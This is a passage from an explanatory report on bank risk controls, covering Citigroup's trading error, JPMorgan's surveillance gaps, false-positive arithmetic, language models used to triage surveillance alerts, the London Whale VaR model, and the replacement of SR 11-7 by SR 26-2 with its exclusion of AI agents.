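|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the value of a single stock order | $2 billion | $250 million, from 5 May |
| Suspension when a stock's price moves | At 15% | At 5%, from 6 May |
| Hard block on a basket's total value | None in London | $4 billion, from 13 May |
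| Hard block on an order's share of average daily trading | None for orders using CitiSmart's algorithms | 95%, from 13 May |

In July 2022 the PRA ordered an independent review of the incident and the firm's equity trading controls. The reviewer found that Citigroup had taken steps to prevent a similar incident, and that senior staff had become involved promptly once they knew about the error. But the firm had tested its controls only within each system. It had never followed a test order from PTE through CitiSmart to see what happened after someone overrode a soft block. By May 2024 Citigroup had still not fixed some of the problems that internal audit and compliance had found, and it planned to do so before the end of 2025.

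The FCA was satisfied that the first changes were enough to prevent a similar incident. They would clearly stop another order of $444 billion, but a mistaken basket worth $3 billion, more than 50 times what the trader intended, would still fall below the new limit on a basket's total. Spread across 349 stocks, it would average less than $9 million each, so many of its orders could also pass the new limit for single stocks. Soft warnings would then be the main protection before trading began. The FCA's dated list of changes covers the limits but does not mention the warning window, HALO's filter or the vacancy on the monitoring desk.

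## JPMorgan's trade surveillance gaps: review after the event

Citigroup's mistaken order moved prices across Europe, so people noticed it within minutes. Someone manipulating a market tries to make the trading look ordinary, which gives live monitors little to react to. Banks mostly look for manipulation afterwards, through surveillance of their order and trade records. For years, the surveillance at JPMorgan, the largest American bank, left out almost all the orders on one exchange.

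### How a bank looks for spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders to move the price, intending to cancel them. Suppose a trader wants to buy 50 futures contracts cheaply. The trader offers to sell 2,000 contracts just above the current price. Other traders see the apparent supply, expect the price to fall and lower their own offers. The trader buys 50 contracts at the lower price and cancels the offer to sell 2,000 a few seconds later.

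A record of completed trades would show only the purchase of 50 contracts, so the bank has to collect every order message (an instruction to place, change or cancel an order). Its software searches these messages for suspicious patterns. A simple rule might raise an alert whenever a trader buys and then, within five seconds, cancels sell orders at least ten times as large. An analyst reads the alert, checks the trader's other orders and any relevant news, and either closes the alert or escalates it to a specialist. If the trading still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the regulator.

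The software cannot identify a trader's intent. Firms that offer to buy and sell all day also cancel orders constantly, for the legitimate reason that prices have moved. Surveillance also cannot prevent a spoof that is over in seconds, though it can expose a trader who spoofs repeatedly.

### More than 99% of one exchange's orders

JPMorgan had a particular reason to take spoofing seriously because in September 2020 it had settled spoofing charges brought by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The charges concerned trading in precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. As part of the settlement, the bank told the CFTC that its systems now covered trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges.

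In June 2021, while connecting a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that its surveillance system was not receiving all the data from other exchanges. The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) describes gaps at 30 or more trading venues, some dating back to at least 2014. On one unnamed American exchange, the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, more than 99% of the total. According to JPMorgan, most of these messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms with "sponsored access", an arrangement in which a client connects directly to the exchange rather than through the bank's systems.

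JPMorgan said it did not know about the gaps when it settled in 2020. Its count of 40 exchanges may have been correct, but a bank can have an exchange on its list and still miss nearly all of that exchange's orders.

The bank had not configured some of its data feeds properly. It checked every quarter that its data was complete, but exempted feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed these were a "golden source" and needed no testing. The exchanges' data may well have been accurate, but JPMorgan wrongly assumed that it had received all of it.

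In 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million. The Federal Reserve fined it about $98.2 million (Sanli, 2024, *JPMorgan Chase Pays $348M Penalties by Fed & OCC*). The CFTC fined it $200 million that year but credited $100 million of the other payments toward that amount, so the bank paid about $448 million in all. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's findings on the size and causes of the gaps, but neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

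The OCC's *Consent Order* also barred the bank from joining new trading venues without the regulator's agreement. It required a complete list of venues, automated checks on their data, effective second-line oversight of both, and a search for misconduct in the activity that surveillance had missed. JPMorgan told the CFTC that it had closed the gaps by 2023. Banking Dive reported that the OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 without explaining why. The publication saw no sign at the time that the Federal Reserve had ended its own order.

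Nobody has shown that a spoofer exploited the gaps. In February 2024 JPMorgan told investors that its review of the missed data was nearly complete and had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. That is somewhat reassuring, but the bank was reviewing itself, and a late search can find only patterns that its rules cover or its analysts recognise.

### Why working alerts gave false comfort

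JPMorgan's coverage on the unnamed exchange was below 1%. If abuse was spread evenly across the orders, software that recognised 90% of the abuse in the orders it checked would have caught less than 0.9% of the total. Better rules or more analysts would have made almost no difference without wider coverage.

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three unnamed firms with faulty surveillance. One firm's rule for insider dealing needed both a price move and a news story, but nobody had switched on the news feed. The rule produced no alerts for more than three years, until the FCA asked the firm about a suspicious trade it had not reported.

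Another firm made a coding error in its rule for corporate bonds, so the rule worked only if the firm traded the bond on the day its price moved. It could therefore miss insider dealing in bonds that rarely traded. The rule still raised a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator, and the firm took this as evidence that the rule worked. In the remaining case, which closely resembles JPMorgan's, a firm's surveillance for several years missed orders from clients connected directly to one venue, while the firm's other orders continued to generate alerts.

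A partial surveillance failure is harder to notice than a complete one because analysts still have plenty of alerts to review, whereas a complete absence of alerts might make a manager suspicious. In 2023 the FCA asked nine investment banks how they tested their rules for one type of abuse, and about half concentrated on calibrating parameters, such as how large a price move should trigger an alert. Calibration cannot reveal that some orders never reached the surveillance system.

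A risk officer could have found JPMorgan's largest gap with a much simpler test, by picking an order at random from the exchange's records and looking for it in the surveillance system. Because more than 99% of messages were missing, one order would almost certainly have been enough. The officer would need to look up about 300 messages to have a 95% chance of finding a gap that affects only 1% of all messages. The sample has to come from the exchange, because a sample from the surveillance system can't contain a missing order.

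This is good work for a second line because it takes little time and doesn't interfere with trades, but it depends on knowing which exchanges to check. A risk officer could compare the official list with the fees the bank pays to exchanges, which would reveal an exchange that someone forgot to register.

A company that uses AI agents can compare its own logs with another outside record, the AI supplier's bill. An employee who connects an agent directly to the supplier, bypassing the company's platform, creates much the same gap as a client with sponsored access.

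### The abuse that Citigroup had no way to detect

A bank can receive an order but have no surveillance rule to detect the kind of abuse it involves. In August 2022 the FCA fined Citigroup's London broker, the firm behind the $444 billion order, £12.6 million for gaps of this kind.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which then applied in Britain, took effect in July 2016. It required firms to look for attempted as well as completed abuse, and to monitor orders as well as trades. Citigroup's surveillance team made a spreadsheet with a row for each type of abuse and a column for each product, to see which combinations its software could detect. The team needed help from another compliance team, which advised the traders and knew the products better.

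In late June 2016 the product team refused to approve the spreadsheet because it disputed many of the entries. A week later, the same team closed its own project on the new regulation as complete. In October the firm's board heard that the work was finished. In fact the firm did not complete the spreadsheet until January 2018, when it showed the following coverage:

| Level of risk | Combinations of abuse and product | Full or partial coverage | No coverage |
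|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (most serious) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Tier 2 | 74 | 39 | 35 |
| Tier 3 | 148 | 61 | 87 |
| Tier 4 | 298 | 55 | 243 |
| Tail risks | 77 | 47 | 30 |

Citigroup had covered all the most serious risks. But the analysis found no coverage for 17 of the 34 share-trading risks in tiers 2 and 3, although the product team had believed that coverage of shares was already good.

Both teams belonged to the second line. Their independence from the traders did not help, because each thought the other was responsible for complying with the surveillance rules. The second line also ran this control, so it needed someone else to check its work. Citigroup budgeted roughly $230,000 for these improvements in 2016 but never spent it, and in 2018 it spent about $14.5 million and 182,000 staff-hours on them.

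### Ten thousand false alerts a day

Closing the gaps in coverage gives analysts more alerts to read, and most alerts are false. Suppose a bank's surveillance system receives 10 million orders a day, of which 100 are abusive. It flags 90% of the abusive orders and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

real alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

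Because innocent orders outnumber abusive ones here by about 100,000 to one, a system that wrongly flags only one innocent order in 1,000 would still raise about 100 false alerts for every abusive order. At ten minutes per alert, the bank would need about 210 analysts working eight hours a day, whereas some of the trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review had only a few analysts.

People use "false-positive rate" for both the share of innocent orders that the system flags (0.1% here) and the share of alerts that are false (99.1%), so the same system can sound excellent or useless. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) puts the rate above 95% in many rule-based systems for detecting money laundering, presumably meaning the share of alerts that are false. The paper describes most trade surveillance as relying on similar fixed rules.

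The bank could make its threshold stricter, or rank the alerts and read only the top ones. Suppose a stricter threshold removes 90% of the false alerts but catches only 70% of the abuse, and a good ranking puts 80% of the real alerts among the first 1,000.

| Method | Alerts read | Real cases among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Use the stricter threshold | 1,070 | 70 | 6.5% |
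| Read the 1,000 highest-ranked alerts | 1,000 | 72 | 7.2% |
| Read 1,000 alerts at random | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

The stricter threshold and the ranking save about the same amount of work, but ranking keeps the unread alerts, so the second line can check what the analysts are missing. In this example, the bank closes 9,090 alerts a day unread, and 18 of them are real. If risk staff read 300 of these at random each day, they should find about 12 real ones in 20 working days. They could then estimate that the ranking leaves around 18 real alerts unread each day, with a plausible range of roughly 9 to 32, and the bank could decide whether to read further down the list.

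Sampling closed alerts cannot find the ten abusive orders a day that never raised an alert. Those ten are among almost 10 million unflagged orders, and someone reading 300 unflagged orders a day would need more than 3,000 days, on average, to reach an abusive one. A more practical test is to run invented examples of spoofing through a test copy of the system and count how many it flags, although this covers only the forms of spoofing that someone has thought of.

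### Language models that close alerts

Language models could read far more alerts than analysts can, but they might close alerts that flag real misconduct. There are few measured results from trade surveillance, partly because there are few confirmed cases. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) notes that many studies test their methods on simulated manipulation instead.

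The London Stock Exchange Group tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on one step of an insider-dealing investigation, in which an analyst decides whether a news story was likely to move the share price. Kellaway and Withanawasam report in *How London Stock Exchange Group is detecting market abuse* that the test used 110 articles analysts had already rated. The model marked six as unlikely to move the price, and the analysts had rated all six the same way.

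The team describes this as 100% precision because all six articles the model cleared were harmless, but a model that was right only 61% of the time would still get six in a row about once in 20 attempts. The team had also refined its instructions to the model by comparing the results with the analysts' ratings, so this was not a fresh test. The analysts had rated 64 articles as sensitive or doubtful, which leaves 46 harmless ones. The model cleared only six of those, so it would have saved little time.

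Nasdaq (2025), which sells surveillance software, announced that a pilot with Saudi Arabia's market regulator had identified 80% of the "pump and dump" schemes in a historical sample. In these schemes, people talk up a share they own and then sell it. Nasdaq gave no figure for false alerts, so it is unclear how much work the system would create for analysts.

Smarsh, which sells software for monitoring employees' messages, has published a more useful comparison. When it applied its filter to one investment bank's existing alerts, the filter reduced review work by 77% and lost 2% of the true positives, according to A-Team Insight's *Smarsh and AWS Target the Governance Gap in AI-Powered Surveillance*. If the filter did equally well on the 10,090 alerts in the example above, analysts would have about 2,320 to read, including 88 of the 90 true positives. But these are a vendor's figures for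 messages at a single bank, and trades may be harder to judge.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a computer security paper, reports less favorable results. Language models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. Of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected, 12 to 17 no longer appeared in the analysts' queue. The paper also reports a test in which one model could close an alert only when its confidence was at least 90% and it rated the risk below a set level. This restored six of the 17 attacks that the model had removed, but it also added 4.6 false alerts a day.

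A better-designed system can miss far fewer attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested several methods on 1,247 security alerts. The best existing method missed 40.4% of the attacks, while the paper's new method missed 3.1%. The new method sent 18.4% of all alerts on for investigation, and 99.3% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless.

That last figure would be far less impressive in trade surveillance. In the worked example, software that closed every alert unread would be right 99.1% of the time and catch nobody. A second line should therefore ask what share of the real cases a model closes. Banks can estimate this by planting known cases among the alerts and by having people review a random sample of the alerts the model closed.

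Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, suggest another test, which they tried on synthetic money-laundering data. They change one important fact in a case, for example by removing a payment to a high-risk company, and check whether the model's recommendation and reasons change accordingly. A risk officer could use this test on real alerts without knowing which involve a crime. It can reveal that a model's explanations have little to do with its decisions, but a model could pass and still be wrong about the case.

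In a November 2025 speech, *Composing the future*, the FCA's director of market oversight, Dominic Holland, welcomed AI in surveillance, provided that firms test and govern it well, and called a human in the loop essential (Holland, 2025). Smarsh says its product always has one. But if review work falls by 77%, people cannot be reading everything they read before. For the alerts that the model filters out, people mainly decide what it may remove and check samples of what it removed.

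## Model risk management, from SR 11-7 (2011) to its replacement in 2026

A bank that uses a model to rank alerts or approve loans cannot check every result, but it can examine the model before anyone relies on it, restrict what staff use it for, and record how often it is wrong. Banks call this model risk management. A credit officer who once approved each loan now helps decide whether the bank may use a model to approve loans, and for which borrowers.

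For 15 years American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it jointly with the OCC on 4 April 2011. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), summarises it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted almost the same text in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains it in full. All three agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026.

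### Models, inventories and effective challenge

Under SR 11-7, a model is a quantitative method that uses theory and assumptions to turn input data into an estimate. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default is a model, and so is an expert's scoring sheet if it produces a number.

The agencies said a model can do harm if it contains errors or if people use a sound model for the wrong purpose. A loan-default model built on data from salaried borrowers may work well for them but badly for the self-employed, even though its code hasn't changed.

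Banks were to keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired. The inventory was to record each model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, who developed and validated it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. Internal audit was to check that the inventory was complete, since an unlisted model was unlikely to be validated.

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on three conditions:

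- **Incentives.** Challengers work separately from the developers, and their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism.
- **Competence.** They know enough about the mathematics and the business to find faults.
- **Influence.** They have the authority, standing and senior support to make others act on what they find.

The FDIC text suggests judging validation's influence by a record of the times it led the bank to change a model or its use. This is a better test than an organisation chart. Citigroup's second line would have struggled to pass a similar test before 2022, despite its many critical reports.

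The agencies also warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users tend to object only to results that hurt them. A trader will quickly find the flaw in a model that overstates a position's risk, but has little reason to look for flaws in a model that understates it.

SR 11-7 treated independence as a way to create good incentives and judged it by results. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work and ran additional tests. Responsibilities followed the usual three lines of defense, and control staff had the authority to restrict models.

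### How validators test a model

Validation has three parts, which a model for predicting defaults among small firms can illustrate.

Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness. They read the developers' evidence, ask why the model uses some facts and ignores others, and check whether the firms in the data resemble the bank's customers. They also change the inputs slightly. If a 1% rise in a firm's revenue moves its estimated chance of default from 2% to 9%, the model is probably unstable.

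Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins to use the model. Staff check that the data are still complete and that only approved people can alter the code. They also compare the model's results with those of another model and study overrides. If loan officers often overrule the model and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

The third part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 firms a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 20 should default. If 45 do, the bank should find out why. Back-testing is a form of this analysis that uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. When outcomes take years to appear, banks should also watch early signs, such as payments missed in the first few months.

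SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to prohibit the model's use or allow it only under very tight constraints until it fixed them.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

The best-known back-test concerns value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. A year has about 250 trading days, so a sound model should have about

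250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches a year

Chance alone will produce more breaches in some years, so a bank has to decide how many to tolerate before it concludes that the model is wrong. The table compares a sound model with one that understates risk, so that losses exceed its forecast on 3% of days. The comparison assumes that one day's breach does not make another more likely.

| Breaches in 250 days | Chance with a sound model | Chance with the faulty model |
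|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 11% | 87% |
| 10 or more | 0.025% | 22% |

A sound model would reach ten breaches in a year only about once in 4,000 years, so ten breaches clearly call for action. SR 11-7 left banks to set their own thresholds, but the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, also sets a threshold of ten.

A threshold of ten rarely flags a sound model, but it misses the faulty one in 78% of years. A threshold of five would catch the faulty model much more often, but it would also wrongly flag a sound one about one year in nine. The agencies therefore told banks to use other tests as well, such as checking whether breaches cluster. With either threshold, the evidence can take months to accumulate while the bank keeps using the model.

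### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The trouble began nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the trader responsible the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the events from emails, recorded telephone calls, interviews and the bank's own 2013 report.

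The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office's VaR limit was $95 million, and the bank-wide limit was $125 million. Both limits used a 95% VaR, a daily loss that the bank expected to exceed on about one day in 20. On 16 January 2012 the office's growing positions pushed VaR over both limits, and the bank remained over the bank-wide limit for four days.

The office could have sold some of its positions, but its chief risk officer told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the most important remedy was a new VaR model, which would cut the portfolio's measured risk by 44%. On 23 January Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time the new model was due. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update*, a 2012 presentation, says the increase was made "in anticipation of lower VaR".

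The case for a new model was not just an excuse. Work on it had begun in 2011, and the bank said that it wanted to comply early with new capital rules. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who designed it, told the Subcommittee that losses had not exceeded the old VaR once in the previous year, when the bank should have expected 12 or 13 breaches. If the days were independent, the chance of this with a sound model was

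0.95^250 ≈ 1 in 370,000

This was good evidence that the old model overstated risk. It was no evidence that the new one measured risk correctly.

The people asking for the model also had a stake in its results. Hagan worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. Javier Martin-Artajo, the head of the trading operation, had asked for it. In December 2011 he had sent the head of the office a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Model changes were to provide more than half of the reduction, although the VaR model accounted for only $500 million of it.

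JPMorgan's Model Review Group, part of the risk division, had to approve the model. On 23 January Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank later acknowledged some evidence that the group had hurried because of this pressure and may have become more willing to overlook flaws. The group approved the model on 30 January. The office's VaR for 27 January was $66 million under the new model, compared with $132 million under the old one.

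### What the reviewers missed

The Model Review Group noted that staff calculated the VaR by hand on spreadsheets, which it called "error prone", and asked for plans to fix this and other problems. But nobody set dates for the plans or completed them, and the group did not follow up. Hagan kept typing data into several spreadsheets every trading day, which often took hours. He told the Subcommittee that the office never gave him enough money for an automated database.

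The group missed other faults entirely. Nobody had submitted one component of the model for approval, and one formula was wrong. According to the bank's 2013 report, a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when Hagan had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the answer should have been 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The bank concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR.

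Finding that error required checking the formulas. Asking why the VaR had halved would have been a much easier test. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and examined any differences. This time the reviewers did not compare the results, and they did only limited back-testing because the office lacked the data for more. Hagan had written that a closely related version of the model should produce higher VaR figures than before. When investigators told him that the first day's figure had dropped by 50%, he said he was very surprised.

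SR 11-7 already covered most of these failures:

| What SR 11-7 asked for | What happened at JPMorgan |
|---|---|
| Validators with no stake in the result | The reviewers belonged to the risk division, but the traders pressed them for a quick approval |
| Significant faults fixed before use, or tight constraints | The group approved the model with its repair plans unfinished |
| A comparison of the old and new models against actual results | The group made no comparison |
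| Strict control of data and code | Staff entered data by hand and often changed formulas |
| Influence over the model | The group found faults, but nobody fixed them |

The case is therefore weak evidence against the guidance, but it shows that a separate reporting line gives little protection when reviewers can record a fault and still approve the model. The bank's 2013 report also found that some of the investment office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices.

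### A limit that stayed at $95 million

The new model reported half as much risk for the same positions, so an unchanged limit allowed about twice as many of them. To keep the limit equally strict, JPMorgan would have had to reduce it to

$95 million × (66 ÷ 132) = $47.5 million

The bank told the Subcommittee about a recommendation to lower the limit to $70 million, but left it at $95 million. Ina Drew, who ran the office, explained that "everything can't happen at once". The limit no longer constrained the traders, and they kept buying. The net face value of the contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to more than $157 billion at the end of March.

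On 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model. Under the old model it would have been $192 million, twice the limit. The new model's figure that day was below even the recommended limit of $70 million, but it would have exceeded a limit of $47.5 million from the start.

Scaling the limit down is debatable, because if the old model exaggerated risk, the old limit was stricter than anyone intended, and the bank might reasonably have wanted to relax it. But that was a decision to take more risk, which senior managers should have made openly. Instead they approved a change in how risk was measured, which allowed the bank to take more of it.

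Other measures did show the danger. One of them estimated in late February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, about as much as it eventually lost. A risk manager in the office said the figures looked "like garbage". The bank's head of model risk, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, replied that the measure had risen because the positions had grown by $33 billion. Venkatakrishnan was independent, competent and right about this, but by the time Drew accepted the figure, it was too late to avoid the losses.

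Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, after the portfolio breached a different limit, but did not order the office to reduce the positions it already held. Bank staff told the Subcommittee that the office's limits were prompts for discussion and had never been "hard stops". The office breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May.

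The bank's regulator, the OCC, did not stop the model either. JPMorgan had sent it copies of notices about the change, which mentioned the large reduction in VaR, but the OCC asked no questions at the time. It later found that the bank's management of its VaR models was an "unsafe and unsound banking practice".

The same weakness can affect any limit that depends on a model's output. A company might let an AI agent approve refunds without a human whenever a separate model scores the customer as low-risk. If an update to the scoring model puts twice as many customers in that group, the agent can approve refunds for twice as many customers, although nobody has changed its limits. The second line should therefore list the limits that depend on each model and review them whenever the model changes.

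### Models that change after validation

JPMorgan changed its model once, and a reviewer had a chance to object. Some models re-estimate their own parameters every night. SR 11-7 called for independent review of recalibrations, and for validation of material changes before the bank put them into use. If a reviewer needed two days for each recalibration, a single model that changed every trading day would need

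250 × 2 = 500 days of review a year

That is work for two full-time reviewers, and they would finish each review after the software had already replaced the version they were reading.

Risk staff can instead validate the procedure that produces the new versions. They decide which data it may use, how far each parameter may move, which tests a new version must pass, and which earlier version the software should restore if the new one fails. The software then applies these conditions every night. These are again limits that people set in advance, and they stop only the kinds of bad recalibration someone thought to test for.

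Frequent changes also weaken outcomes analysis. If a VaR model recalibrates monthly, each version produces only about 21 days of results. A sound 99% model would have no breaches in that time 81% of the time, and the faulty model in the earlier example would have none 53% of the time. A month without breaches is therefore weak evidence that the current version is sound. A full year's record can still show whether the recalibration procedure has worked on average.

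In Britain, the PRA addresses dynamic recalibration in SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk management, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. It also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the bank's overall approach. This matters for models that change themselves, because a loss may come from a version that no developer or committee approved.

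A bank can track gradual change by running a frozen copy of the last validated version alongside the live one. This extends SR 11-7's advice to test an adjusted model in parallel with the original. If the two versions' outputs increasingly differ, the live model has moved far from the one people examined. The live version may still be better, since markets and customers also change. The FDIC text makes the same point about comparisons with other models, where a difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove an error.

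Models bought from outside suppliers are harder to check because the bank may not see the code. SR 11-7 told banks to obtain the supplier's test results, rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models, monitor performance on their own customers, and plan for losing the supplier. The agencies expected suppliers to update their products when necessary, but did not ask banks to require notice before an update takes effect.

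A bank can check for unannounced updates itself by running the same 300 past cases through the model every morning. As in the search for missing order messages, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a change that affects 1% of cases. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, a single different answer shows that something has changed. Language models can vary their answers without any update, so the bank would have to measure the normal variation and look for an increase. With either kind of software, the bank could miss an update that affects only rare cases.

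### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, introduces the same text for the banks the OCC supervises. The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* reports that the FDIC withdrew its 2017 adoption of SR 11-7.

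| Subject | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods, whether simple or complex | Complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Banks it is meant for | All, in proportion to size and model use; the FDIC generally exempted those under $1 billion | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
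| Use before validation | Possible where data are lacking or staff grant a temporary exception, with extra controls | Possible in cases such as "an urgent business need", with extra controls |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new definition leaves out simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would exclude a rule that refuses refunds above £500, but still cover JPMorgan's VaR model, which ran on spreadsheets but applied statistical theory. Excluding fixed rules is reasonable because statistical validation adds little to them. They still need testing, as Knight Capital showed when it lost $460 million through a router that made no forecasts.

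The guidance may also be relevant to a bank with $30 billion or less in assets if it uses unusually many models or unusually complex ones, or if it does more than traditional community banking.

Banks should put the most effort into the models that matter most, judged by how much business depends on them and what the bank uses them for. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to list it and watch for signs that it is becoming important. The agencies generally regard models for managing financial risk as riskier than others, so a VaR model like JPMorgan's would still need close scrutiny.

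The agencies say that failure to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote in the Federal Reserve's version adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC's finding against JPMorgan's VaR models concerned unsafe or unsound practices, so a regulator could still make it. In 2012 a binding regulation also required independent validation of the models that banks used to calculate their capital. But an examiner who finds a missing inventory or an unfinished repair plan can no longer object just because the bank hasn't followed the guidance. The examiner has to show that the practice is unsafe or breaks a law, which is much easier after a loss.

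The agencies attribute the changes to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. They wanted to clarify the principles and let each bank fit its practices to its risks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate every model annually. This flexibility has some merit, because a small bank with three simple models gains little from a programme designed for JPMorgan, and its risk staff can spend the time saved on larger risks. But neither the Federal Reserve's letter nor the OCC's bulletin quantifies the burden of the old guidance or the number of faults that less frequent reviews might miss.

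The London Whale case counts most against the change that allows for an urgent business need. JPMorgan's traders believed they had an urgent need to end a breach of their limit. SR 26-2 asks banks with such a need to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely, but it omits the old advice to withhold a model with significant deficiencies until the bank has fixed them. A bank could write that advice into its own policy and state that relief from a limit is not an urgent need.

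The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how the bank organises its risk department, which is similar to what SR 11-7 said. In the new text, they keep effective challenge and still expect challengers to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But they drop the earlier advice to tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, although pay was one of the Parliamentary Commission's concerns.

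### Why agents fall outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other kinds of AI. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional machine learning model that a bank uses to score alerts for suspected money laundering, but not to a language model that reads the same alerts and closes them, although the language model may have more effect on what investigators see.

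For systems outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management and governance. A bank is therefore still responsible for overseeing an agent, but it has no agreed standard for doing so, and a second-line officer has less to cite when the business wants to move faster.

SR 11-7 might not have covered many agents anyway. It required a model's output to be quantitative, and an email to a customer or a change to a computer program is not a quantitative estimate. The agencies said in 2011 that qualitative methods outside the definition should still go through "a rigorous control process", which is firmer than the 2026 wording but gives few details.

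The old tests may also work poorly on agents. Validators can compare a VaR forecast with the next day's loss, but they may have no single correct answer against which to check an agent's reply to a customer's complaint. They can ask a credit modeller to justify each variable, but a bank that rents a language model cannot explain most of what determines its output. Requiring the same documents for agents as for older models could produce long validation reports that are little help in predicting what the agent will do.

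These difficulties concern parts of validation and do not justify leaving out the rest. A bank can list its agents, record what each one may do, give independent staff authority to restrict them, and test new versions before release. It can also measure outcomes where an agent's results can be checked, such as whether a refund matched what the customer had paid. The rapid change that the agencies cite is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but not to omit these basic practices.

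The guidance will cover only part of some systems. A lending agent might collect an applicant's documents, obtain a score from a conventional credit model, and approve the loan. The guidance covers the score but not the agent's decision to rely on it, even though using a sound model for the wrong borrower falls under one of the two kinds of model risk that the agencies described in 2011. A validator who examined only the credit model could pass it while the agent was sending it applications from people it was not built to assess.

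When it announced the new guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Almost three months later, on 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It also observed that countries' approaches to model and AI risk were increasingly diverging.

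## Bank supervisors and AI agents: the OCC framework of November 2026

The American agencies' April 2026 guidance on models left out AI agents. On 4 November one of those agencies, the OCC, issued a framework that covers them. The title of the bulletin that introduces it, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026; Bulletin 2026-54), is misleading because "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that American law had called artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term comes from an executive order published in October 2026.

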